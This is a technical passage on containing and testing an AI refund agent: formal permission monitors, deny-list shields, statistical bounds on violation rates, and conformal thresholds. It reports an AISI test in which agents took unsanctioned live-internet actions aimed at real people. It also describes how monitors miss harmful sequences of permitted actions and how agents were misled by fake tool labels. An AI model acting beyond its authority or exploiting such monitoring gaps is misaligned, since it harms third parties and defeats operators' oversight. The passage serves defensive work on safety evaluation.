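Michael and Roesner's survey, current as of early summer 2026, predates Tether. They reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and found three recurring aims: little work for the user, policies with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Twelve proposals reduce the user's work, eleven use formal policies, and twelve have deterministic enforcement. No proposal fully achieves all three aims. Of the twelve that reduce the user's work, five have deterministic enforcement and two use formal policies, but none has both.

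None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement is correct, either. Two include a formal analysis of their design, but nobody has verified the code that implements it. Six define no threat model, so a buyer cannot tell which attacks they are meant to withstand.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four relied at least sometimes on asking the user to approve actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Claude and Codex also seemed to use a language model to review actions, which spares users the questions but gives them little insight into or control over the decisions. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Because the products are closed, these findings come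 from using them, not from reading their code.

Tether has formal policies and deterministic enforcement, but its policy took many rounds of refinement, so it does not meet the aim of requiring little work. That matters less to the shop than to a private user, because the shop writes one policy for all its customers and can spend a month on it. The lack of verified enforcement is a bigger problem for the shop, and even Tether's enforcement has been tested but not verified.

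### Deny rules copied from written policies

A solver can compare a policy with a requirement only if someone has written the requirement down correctly. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how often people and language models write requirements incorrectly. In the systems they studied, a small trusted program called a shield refuses every access request on a deny list and lets a learned component decide the rest. Someone has to write the deny list, usually from the organisation's policy documents.

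The audit used five public access-control policies that exist both as prose and as formal rules. An author read the prose and wrote a deny rule for each sentence that sounded like a prohibition. Three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) did the same, with access only to the prose and a list of the available attributes. The researchers then froze the rules and checked each one against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy. A deny rule failed if it covered even one request that the formal policy grants.

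Some deny rules were wrong when written because the writer had read "authors can read their own items" as "only authors can read them". The researchers counted these separately and focused on rules that transcribed an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do Y". Of these, the author got 16 of 23 wrong, and the language models got 63 of 109 wrong. The largest model did best, but it still got half of its rules wrong.

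The cause is how policy documents are written. One policy says "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", but a few rules later it lets auditors read invoices. The "only" applied just to its own subsection, but the deny rule transcribed from it applied everywhere, so it locked the auditors out. The researchers traced more than 137,000 wrongly denied requests. Rules other than the one being transcribed had granted 97% of them, and for 86%, the granting rules were all in other subsections. Limiting each deny rule to the organisation named in the section heading fixed only 11 of 79 faulty rules.

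Without the check, the four deny lists would have withheld between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. An operator might not notice, because a wrong denial looks the same as caution by the learned component. Spot checks are a poor substitute. If a faulty rule affects 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 misses the fault about half the time.

Deny rules can also be empty, meaning that they match no request. Of the 113 rules that the language models wrote, 12 were empty. One policy restricts "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in its data is unregistered, so a faithful rule has nothing to deny. An empty rule always passes the check, because it cannot wrongly deny a request. The shop would have the same problem if it denied refunds on orders marked "fraud" while its database used the code "FR". Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also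 require each rule to match at least one request.

These error rates are not estimates for organisations in general, because every explicit restriction came from two of the five policies, both written for several organisations that share one system. The audit also treats the formal rules as correct. In a real company, a conflict between "only sales" and "auditors too" might mean that the auditors' permission is the mistake. The check finds the conflict, but someone who knows the company has to decide whether the restriction or the permission is wrong.

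### A shield is exactly as good as its list

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati state the limits of a shield as a lemma. Let *H* be the set of requests on the deny list. For a request *x* on which the learned component proposes action *a*, the shield's output is

a refusal if *x* is in *H*, and *a* otherwise.

The shield prevents any grant for requests in *H*, even if an attacker completely controls the learned component. It changes nothing for requests outside *H*, so unsafe grants there are as frequent as they would be without it. The lemma assumes that the shield's code is correct and that the shield runs on every request and receives accurate information about it.

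The lemma's proof takes a few lines, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati do not present it as a discovery. But a vendor can truthfully advertise a verified shield whose list is full of mistakes, because verifying the shield does not test the list. A longer list leaves fewer unsafe requests uncovered, but each new rule copied from a document may also block legitimate users. In the audit, removing the faulty rules eliminated wrong denials, but for the invoice policy, the remaining rules covered at most 3% of the requests that should be refused.

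The shop can instead block every action except those the policy lists as permitted. An omission then causes a refusal rather than an unsafe action, which is usually the better mistake when money is involved. A corresponding version of the lemma holds here, in which the monitor stops every action outside the list but has no effect on a bad action inside it.

### When every action is permitted

A series of permitted actions can still lead to a result nobody wanted. If the refund agent accepts 40 false complaints in a day and pays $120 on each, every payment is within the limit for its order, and the total of $4,800 is under the daily cap. Sistla and colleagues describe the same problem in coding work, where an agent can put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. They found that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other required reading the content, which no formal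 monitor can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, and some of these actions were aimed at real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off some of the models' safety filters. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The investigation found no resulting harm outside the test, and AISI cautions that a few events under unusual conditions do not show how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

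Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the incident as a gap between capability, which is what the environment lets the agent do, and authority, which is what people meant to allow. AISI's agents could contact anyone on the internet, but they only had authority to fetch tools for a test. Bhushan proposes narrowing permissions each time one component hands work to another. If the refund agent asked a second agent to query a courier, the second agent would get short-lived permission to send one message about one order.

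Narrower permissions shrink the gap, but they can't close it for wrongful refunds, which need the same permissions as rightful ones.

A boundary caps the damage whatever the model does, so boundaries are worth improving despite this limit, which is sometimes taken as a reason to work on better models instead. If the monitor covers every way of paying out money, the shop can lose at most $5,000 a day, and it can rely on that figure without estimating the model's honesty or skill. AISI similarly concluded that containment in its own tests "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it is adding finer controls on network access.

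How much the cap helps depends on how tight it is. An agent with open internet access can reach almost anyone. Even a cap of $5,000 a day allows losses of about $1.8 million a year, and it doesn't show how much of that the shop will lose. To find out, the shop has to measure how often the agent makes wrongful refunds that the policy permits.

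## Bounding the violation rate from tests

The shop can measure this rate by running the agent on many cases and counting the wrongful refunds. The calculations below assume a frozen agent, so the harness restores the same dated copy of the agent's notes before every case.

The shop draws *n* cases at random from its July to September records and runs the agent on each. A simulated customer answers the agent's questions, because the agent may ask something the original customer was never asked. A reviewer then decides whether each run included a wrongful refund. The cases are old enough that the 60 days in which the facts of a case may emerge have already passed.

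### What a clean test supports

Let *p* be the agent's true violation rate. One case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent cases all pass with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 598, this comes to 4.99%. An agent with a violation rate of 0.5% or more would therefore complete 598 cases without a violation less than 5% of the time, so 598 clean cases support "at most 0.5%" at 95% confidence. With 597 cases, the figure is 5.02%, slightly above the 5% limit.

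The limit for *n* clean cases is the value of *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this formula to a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and calculates that the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. The paper also points out that these approvals measure the failure rate while a person is reviewing the agent, but the operator needs to know the rate after that review ends.

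*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a test record of about the size the shop needs, for language models that translate written requirements into an engineering notation. All 604 cases ended with valid output, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But only 51% were valid at the first attempt, and repeated correction made the rest valid. The 0.5% bound therefore applies to the models together with the correction loop, on prompts like those in the test.

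### When some cases fail

With *k* violations in *n* cases, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer violations would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) = 0.05.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The solution to the equation is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which dates from 1934. With *k* = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes the solution as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which can be computed with a spreadsheet function.

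Suppose the agent makes wrongful refunds in 2 of 1,000 cases. The observed rate is 0.2%, but the upper limit is about 0.63%, so the shop cannot claim "at most 0.5%". The result does not show that the agent's true rate exceeds 0.5% either, but a longer test might show whether it does.

The common textbook interval based on the normal distribution puts the upper limit at 0.43%, so the agent would wrongly pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned control policies, rejects this interval because it contains the true rate too rarely when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. When a test finds no failures, the interval's upper limit is zero.

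The shop can allow for a few violations if it plans a larger test from the start.

| Violations allowed | Cases needed to support "at most 0.5%" at 95% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 93% |

In every row, a bad agent has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that a good agent fails varies. An agent whose violation rate is a fifth of the allowed limit would fail the 598-case test almost half the time, and the shop might then spend weeks repairing an agent that already met the requirement.

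### Looking at the results early

Each row of the table is valid on its own, but moving to the next row after a violation gives an agent whose true rate is just above 0.5% several chances to pass. Suppose the shop runs 598 cases, finds one violation, and extends the test to 947 cases, then finds another and extends it to 1,258. With all four rows available, such an agent passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

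Checking the results more often makes this worse. If the shop recalculates the 95% limit after every case and never stops, the limit will at some point fall below the agent's true rate, whatever that rate is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a separate calibration for any acceptance rule that a tester chooses after seeing results.

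The shop can commit to a number of cases in advance, or it can use an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds however often anyone looks and whenever the test stops. Such a test works like a series of bets. The null hypothesis, which the shop hopes to refute, is that the agent's violation rate is 0.5% or more. The shop starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets against this hypothesis on every case. It first picks a rate *q* that it thinks the agent can achieve, say 0.1%. Then it multiplies its money by

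- (1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.005), or about 1.004, after a clean case
- *q*/0.005, or 0.2, after a violation.

If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the expected multiplier is 0.995 × 1.004 + 0.005 × 0.2 ≈ 1. If the true rate is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. The shop's expected wealth therefore cannot grow if the null hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. Suppose the shop stops betting as soon as it has $20. If the probability of getting there were above 1 in 20, its expected wealth would be more than $1, which is impossible with these bets under the null hypothesis. The shop can therefore check its wealth after every case and, if it reaches $20, stop and claim "at most 0.5%" at 95% confidence.

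With *q* = 0.1%, the shop needs 747 clean cases to reach $20, compared with 598 in the fixed test, and each violation adds about 400 to that number. If the shop instead bets everything by setting *q* to zero, it reaches $20 after 598 clean cases, but a single violation leaves it with nothing. The fixed test with no violations allowed is the same bet. The shop may also change *q* between cases, provided it bases the change only on earlier results.

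To get an upper limit on the violation rate instead of a yes or no, the shop runs the same kind of bet against every possible rate and reports the highest one it has not refuted. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates the failure rates of programs using a limit that remains valid whenever testing stops, and finds that this increases the number of runs by only a small factor.

### The cost of rare events

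By the rule of three, bounding the violation rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 test cases with no violations, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, reviewing the 598 cases takes about 50 hours, and reviewing the 3 million takes 250,000 hours.

Most public safety tests of language models are too small to show that a violation rate is below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. Even if a model produces no harmful output on all 2,100, the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would still get through a set of 313 prompts without a violation 73% of the time.

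Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago with much lower failure rates. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

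The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli also ruled out two apparent ways around this problem. The first is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from a program that had become more reliable with each repair. On that trend, 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults left after each repair are rarer and so harder to find.

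The other way to try to avoid long tests is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But this calculation is wrong if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli show that testing for such rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. For the same reason, a shop that has a second language model approve each refund can't simply multiply the two models' error rates.

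The argument is only about what testing can show; a system may in fact be that reliable. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Cheaper computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for judging results is right. Similarly, the shop could probably afford a million simulated customers, but it would then have to trust the simulation and an automated judge.

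### Starting from prior evidence

A tester who already has reason to trust a system needs less new evidence. In Bayesian statistics, the tester expresses that trust as a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with almost no prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An engineer who wants a median of a million hours until the next failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

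A good record on earlier projects gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all of ten earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed on the eleventh is 11/12. The projects also have to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software. The shop has the same difficulty when a vendor offers the previous model's clean record as evidence for the new one.

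Proofs provide a different kind of prior evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, evidence that software has no faults supports a *probability of perfection*, the probability that the software will never fail, and should not be turned into a particular failure rate. A shop could reasonably assign a high probability of perfection to its monitor, but not to the language model, because the monitor is short and a solver has checked its policy.

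### Testing hard cases more often

If failures concentrate in a few types of case, a tester can learn more by oversampling those types and correcting for it afterwards. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varying the names and numbers in problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were unevenly spread, and on one template, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

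The method starts with random versions, finds the values that occur in failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. It then weights each result by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the probability of that version in ordinary use and *Q* is its probability in the test. The weighted failures, averaged over all tests, give an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate, as long as *Q* is above zero wherever failures can occur.

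For example, suppose partial deliveries make up 2% of the shop's cases but 50% of the test cases. A violation in a partial delivery then counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a violation, and one in any other case counts as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. The reduction was often much smaller. For one model and template, it was about 4 to 16 times, depending on how many answers they combined by majority vote. They left out model-template pairs with too few failures to estimate, where a shop would most want help.

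The shop needs to know *P* to calculate the weights, which is easy for generated mathematics problems and harder for complaints. It can count partial deliveries in its records, but it can't count customers who lie convincingly. It also has to keep testing ordinary cases, because one violation of an unexpected type would carry a large weight. The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to weighted failures, so the shop needs a different interval and should check by simulation that it covers the true rate as often as the stated confidence level requires.

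### Building the bound from parts

Some cases need no test because the agent cannot break the bound in them. Suppose the monitor blocks all refunds in cases where the customer only asks about delivery dates, which make up 40% of the total. The shop can draw 598 cases at random, count about 240 of them as clean without running the agent, and test the other 358 or so.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies the same idea to ordinary programs. If a proof covers all inputs except a region with probability *w*, the overall failure rate is at most *w* times the failure rate within that region. Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion normally requires about 3 billion runs without a failure. If the unproved region has a probability of one in a thousand, about 3 million such runs inside it are enough.

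*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for cars, drones and other machines with learned components. Engineers write a contract for each component, with an assumption and a guarantee. The component satisfies its contract on a run if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. For example, a radar contract assumes that the car ahead is at least a certain width and guarantees that the measured distance is nearly correct.

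Engineers can support a contract with a machine-checked proof, with simulated tests and a Clopper–Pearson limit, or with an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then combines the contracts and records what supports each one.

In an emergency braking system, tests showed that the perception contract holds in at least 92.55% of simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence. Vin and colleagues assumed at least 99% for the brakes, also at 99.9%. In the worst case, the two never fail on the same run, so the failure rates add up:

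100% − 7.45% − 1% = 91.55%.

The confidence falls to 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Without that assumption, the two 0.1% chances of error add up to at most 0.2%, so the confidence is still at least 99.8%.

The tool raised this guarantee from 91.55% to 94.59%, with the same eight hours of computing, by using what the engineers knew about the sensors. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. The manufacturers' specifications cover both sensors in 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues tested only the remaining 65%.

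In the drone example, all 1,752 flights testing the whole drone were clean, which the tool reports as "Minimum 99.61% Correctness with 99.90% Confidence". The zero-failure formula gives the same 99.61%. When the team built the case from parts, it counted 1,738 clean simulated flights together with 1,980 situations that the proofs and specifications covered, and the guarantee rose to 99.81%.

The extra 0.2 points therefore depend on specifications that the study did not test. If a sensor is worse than its manufacturer promises, the study's treatment of the 1,980 situations is no longer justified. The guarantees also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

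Developers sometimes check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by dividing it into milestones and testing each from a prepared starting point. The resulting bound on the whole task depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it tries again after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate this bound for an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of it completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, the same results support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. A fraudster who can resume a half-finished refund case has the same advantage over one who must start again.

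Their calculation also requires that the success rate at each milestone stays below its tested limit whatever happened earlier. A shared hidden cause can break this condition. If an unknown weakness, present with probability *r*, lets an attacker pass two milestones, the attacker passes both with probability *r*, but multiplying the two rates gives only *r*².

### A bound on agents that choose tools

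*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applied the Clopper–Pearson limit to agents that pick a tool from a large public collection, where anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description. The collection started with 300 ordinary tools, and each trial had ten rounds. In each round, a language model wrote five new tool descriptions, then observed which tool the agent chose before writing the next five. The agent passed a trial only if it chose a satisfactory tool in every round.

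Each result comes from 1,000 trials. The four agents chose a satisfactory tool 71% to 77% of the time when no tools were added. With added tools that looked more authoritative but could not do the job, the upper limit on the pass rate was about 20%, at 95% confidence. Adding many near-copies of existing tools had about the same effect. Labels such as "[official]" were enough to mislead the agents. None of the five defences the team tried raised the upper limit above 50% in either setting.

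An upper limit of 20% on passing means that the agents fail at least 80% of these trials. A lower limit on failure can justify rejecting an agent, but the shop needs an upper limit on failure to approve one. The 80% also comes from testing small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in trials designed to mislead, where one bad choice in ten rounds counts as a failure. It does not estimate how often agents choose badly in ordinary use.

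### Wrong labels

The study by Yeon and colleagues used rules and a language model to judge the outcomes. In an audit of 200 outcomes, people agreed with the judge 93% of the time, and correcting the errors they found moved the two worst limits by at most five percentage points. That is accurate enough to support a claim that agents fail 80% of the time, but a judge that is wrong several percent of the time couldn't show that an agent fails less than 0.5% of the time, because most of the recorded violations could be the judge's own mistakes.

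Missed violations make the agent look safer than it is. If the shop's reviewer overlooks one wrongful refund in five, 598 clean cases support an upper bound of only 0.625% on the violation rate, and the shop needs 748 clean cases to support 0.5%. False alarms make the agent look worse. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of cases, an agent that commits no violations will be marked down for about six in 598 cases and fail the test.

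A second reviewer can recheck every reported violation, since there will be few of them. Violations that the first reviewer missed are harder to find among hundreds of cases marked as clean. To estimate how often the first reviewer misses violations, the shop can mix some known wrongful refunds into that reviewer's pile and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Cases that fail together

The formulas assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the shop has only 50 real complaints and asks a language model to reword each one 20 times, producing 1,000 cases. If these were independent and the tests found no violations, the upper limit would be 0.3%. But if the agent handles all versions of a complaint alike, the shop has effectively tested only 50 cases, and the limit is 5.8%.

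The truth probably lies between these two figures, but a test with no failures cannot show where, because it gives no evidence of whether failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count the 50 complaints. Running the same complaint many times shows how much the agent's answers vary on that complaint, but gives no information about complaints the shop didn't include. Real records can be correlated too, for instance when a courier's strike produces 200 nearly identical cases in one week.

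An anytime-valid test does not solve this problem. Its guarantee holds only if, under the null hypothesis, each new case has at least a 0.5% chance of a violation, whatever the earlier results. Twenty rewordings of a complaint that the agent has just handled correctly don't meet that condition, because its success on the original makes a violation on the rewordings less likely.

### Tests chosen because the agent passes them

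Suppose the agent fails 2 of 1,000 cases, and the shop rewrites the prompt until it passes both. The shop cannot then use 0 violations in 1,000 to claim a limit of 0.3%, because it fitted the new prompt to those two cases and the change may have introduced faults elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini likewise see no way to gain confidence in a repair to ordinary software except a long run without failures afterward. The shop can keep the 1,000 cases for development, but it needs new ones for the bound.

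Choosing among several tested versions also raises the chance of a wrong approval. If the shop tests ten versions of the agent, each with a true violation rate just above 0.5%, on separate sets of 598 cases, the chance that at least one version shows no violations is about 40%. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval at 5%, the shop can allow each version a 0.5% chance of being wrongly approved, which raises the number of clean cases needed per version from 598 to 1,058. Removing "unrealistic" cases after seeing which ones the agent fails is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many cases would have been removed if the agent had failed different ones. The shop should decide which cases count before the first run.

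An auditor may also choose the bound itself after looking at the test data. For example, the logs might show no wrongful refunds on orders under $80, and the auditor might want to report this as a rule the agent follows. Because the auditor picked the rule for fitting the sample, a limit on its violation rate calculated as if the rule had been chosen in advance is too low. If the auditor had considered 100 rules, each could be allowed only a 0.05% chance of error to keep the total at 5%. The shop would then need 1,517 cases to support the 0.5% limit for any of the 100 rules that no case violates.

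This sum no longer works if the rule's threshold can be any amount of money, because there are too many possible rules to divide the 5% among. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) handles such families with a result from learning theory. With high probability, a large enough sample will contain a violation of every rule in the family that the system breaks more often than the chosen limit. When it does, the limit holds for every rule with no violations in the sample, however many there are.

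The required sample size depends on the chosen limit, the confidence level and the flexibility of the family of rules, but not on how complicated the tested system is. Blohm measures flexibility by the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into violations and non-violations in every possible way. A family of rules that differ only in a single threshold, such as "no wrongful refunds on orders under *t* dollars", has a VC dimension of 1. Families whose rules combine many thresholds have a higher VC dimension and need more cases. The auditor has to choose the family before looking at the data, and needs a fresh sample to support any new type of rule thought of while reading the logs.

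## Setting a run-time threshold with a controlled error rate

Suppose the test finds wrongful refunds in about 2% of cases, four times the shop's limit of 0.5%. The shop may still be able to use the agent if the agent issues only the refunds that look safe and leaves the rest to a person. The harness computes a risk score for each proposed refund and releases the refund only if the score is below a threshold. The shop then has to find a threshold that keeps wrongful refunds within its limit.

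The shop can use almost any method to produce the score. It could train a classifier on past refunds, or run the agent ten times on the same case and count how often the decision changes. A bad score sends more cases to a person than necessary, but the guarantees below still hold as long as the shop finalizes the score before calibration and builds it from data not used for calibration.

### Conformal risk control step by step

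*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose the threshold from *n* calibration cases. Assuming at most one proposed refund per case, the method works as follows for the shop.

1. Run the frozen agent on the calibration cases without paying anyone. Record each proposed refund's risk score, and have a reviewer decide whether the refund is wrongful.
2. For each possible threshold, give a case a loss of 1 if its refund is wrongful and the score is below the threshold. Give it a loss of 0 otherwise.
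3. Add up the losses, add 1, and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is within the target.

The loss can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, such as the unjustified share of a payment, as long as raising the threshold never lowers the loss.

Suppose the shop has 999 calibration cases, 20 of them with a wrongful refund. The five lowest scores among those 20 are 0.12, 0.19, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.34.

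| Threshold | Wrongful refunds that pass | (Sum of losses + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 0.34 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.35 | 5 | 0.6% |

The shop sets the threshold at 0.34 because at most four violations may pass. The reviewer has to label the high-scoring refunds too, because nobody knows in advance where the threshold will fall. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which adjusts a threshold while the model is still training, also runs its verifier on every output, including those it withholds.

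The added 1 counts the next case, whose outcome is still unknown, as a violation. It also sets a minimum sample size of 199 cases. With fewer, 1/(*n* + 1) is above 0.5%, so no threshold qualifies and every refund goes to a person.

To see why the rule works, suppose somebody knew the outcome of the next case and chose the highest threshold at which at most 5 of all 1,000 cases are violations that pass. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it has at most a 0.5% chance of being one of those violations. The shop doesn't know the outcome, so it counts the next case as a violation, which makes its threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold can't let more violations pass, so the 0.5% limit still holds.

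### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration cases and the next case. If the shop repeated the procedure many times, each time with 999 new calibration cases and a new next case, the agent would make a wrongful refund in the next case at most 0.5% of the time.

The proof requires the next case to be equally likely to be any of the 1,000. This holds if the cases are exchangeable, which means they are equally likely to appear in any order (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). If someone removed the dates from the 1,000 case files and shuffled them, nobody could do better than guess which one came last. Random draws from a single pool of cases are exchangeable, but a new case breaks the condition if it comes from a customer who has learned which stories get low scores, or if the agent's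 notes have changed since calibration.

Even under exchangeability, the shop may get a bad threshold. In one experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, the target was to miss at most 10% of the polyp area in medical images on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The method met its target on average, but many individual splits exceeded it. Some of that spread came from the limited size of the test sets.

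If the cases are also independent, the true violation rate of the chosen threshold follows a beta distribution, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give its formula. With the shop's numbers, the rate is above 0.5% for about 44% of calibration samples and above 0.91% for 5% of them.

A shop that wants more assurance about its own threshold can use the method in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). The method computes the Clopper–Pearson limit at each threshold and picks the highest threshold whose limit is at most 0.5%. With 999 cases, at most one violation may pass instead of four, so the threshold drops from 0.34 to 0.19. The true rate at the chosen threshold is then at most 0.5% for at least 95% of calibration samples. The method requires independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

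The shop can try many thresholds without raising its chance of picking an unsafe one above 5%, whereas trying many versions of an agent can raise the chance of error. The true rate can only rise with the threshold, so the shop can pick an unsafe threshold only if the computed limit is too low at the point where the true rate crosses 0.5%. That happens for at most 5% of samples.

Both methods count wrongful refunds as a share of all cases, including those that go to a person. If the agent refers 40% of cases, wrongful refunds in 0.5% of all cases amount to about 0.83% of the cases it decides itself. The error rate among decided cases is harder to control because it can fall as the threshold rises, if most of the added refunds are good. Ordinary conformal risk control can then miss its target by a wide margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restores a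 guarantee that holds on average, with slack that grows with how far the threshold moves when one calibration case is removed.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) controls the same rate with high probability. The method tests thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, for instance from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it reaches, so testing each threshold at the 5% level keeps the chance of approving any unsafe threshold to at most 5%.

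### How many cases the agent must hand over

An agent that lowers its error rate by declining cases must decline a minimum number of them, however well the shop sets the threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates this minimum for language models that produce structured output, such as database fields. Kotte uses "conformal risk control" to mean a high-probability limit on the error rate among the outputs a model gives, not the 2022 method of the same name.

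Let μ be the average loss when the model answers everything, α the target among the answers it gives, and *M* the largest possible loss on one answer. If μ is above α, the model must abstain on at least this share of inputs:

(μ − α)/(*M* − α).

With a base risk of 2%, a target of 0.5% and a maximum loss of 1, this comes to 0.015/0.995, or about 1.5%.

The formula comes from adding up losses. If the agent decides a share *p* of the cases, they contribute at most α*p* to the average loss, and the referred cases would have contributed at most *M*(1 − *p*). So μ ≤ α*p* + *M*(1 − *p*), and solving for 1 − *p* gives the minimum share of cases to refer. In 1,000 cases with 20 wrongful refunds, the shop has to refer about 15 of the 20. Referring only about 15 cases in total is enough if the score ranks every wrongful refund above every rightful one.

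Real scores don't perfectly separate wrongful refunds from other cases. Suppose the 200 riskiest-looking cases contain 16 of the 20 wrongful refunds. Referring all 200 leaves 4 wrongful refunds in 800 cases, exactly 0.5%, but a person handles 20% of the cases instead of 1.5%. If the score is unrelated to the outcome, about 2% of the remaining cases are wrongful refunds wherever the shop puts the threshold, so the agent must refer everything.

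Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. On a standard test of finding names in text, the largest model had a base risk of 24%, so it had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target. The smallest model's base risk was 42%, which raised the minimum to 35.6%. The best of three statistical bounds could certify a threshold for only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

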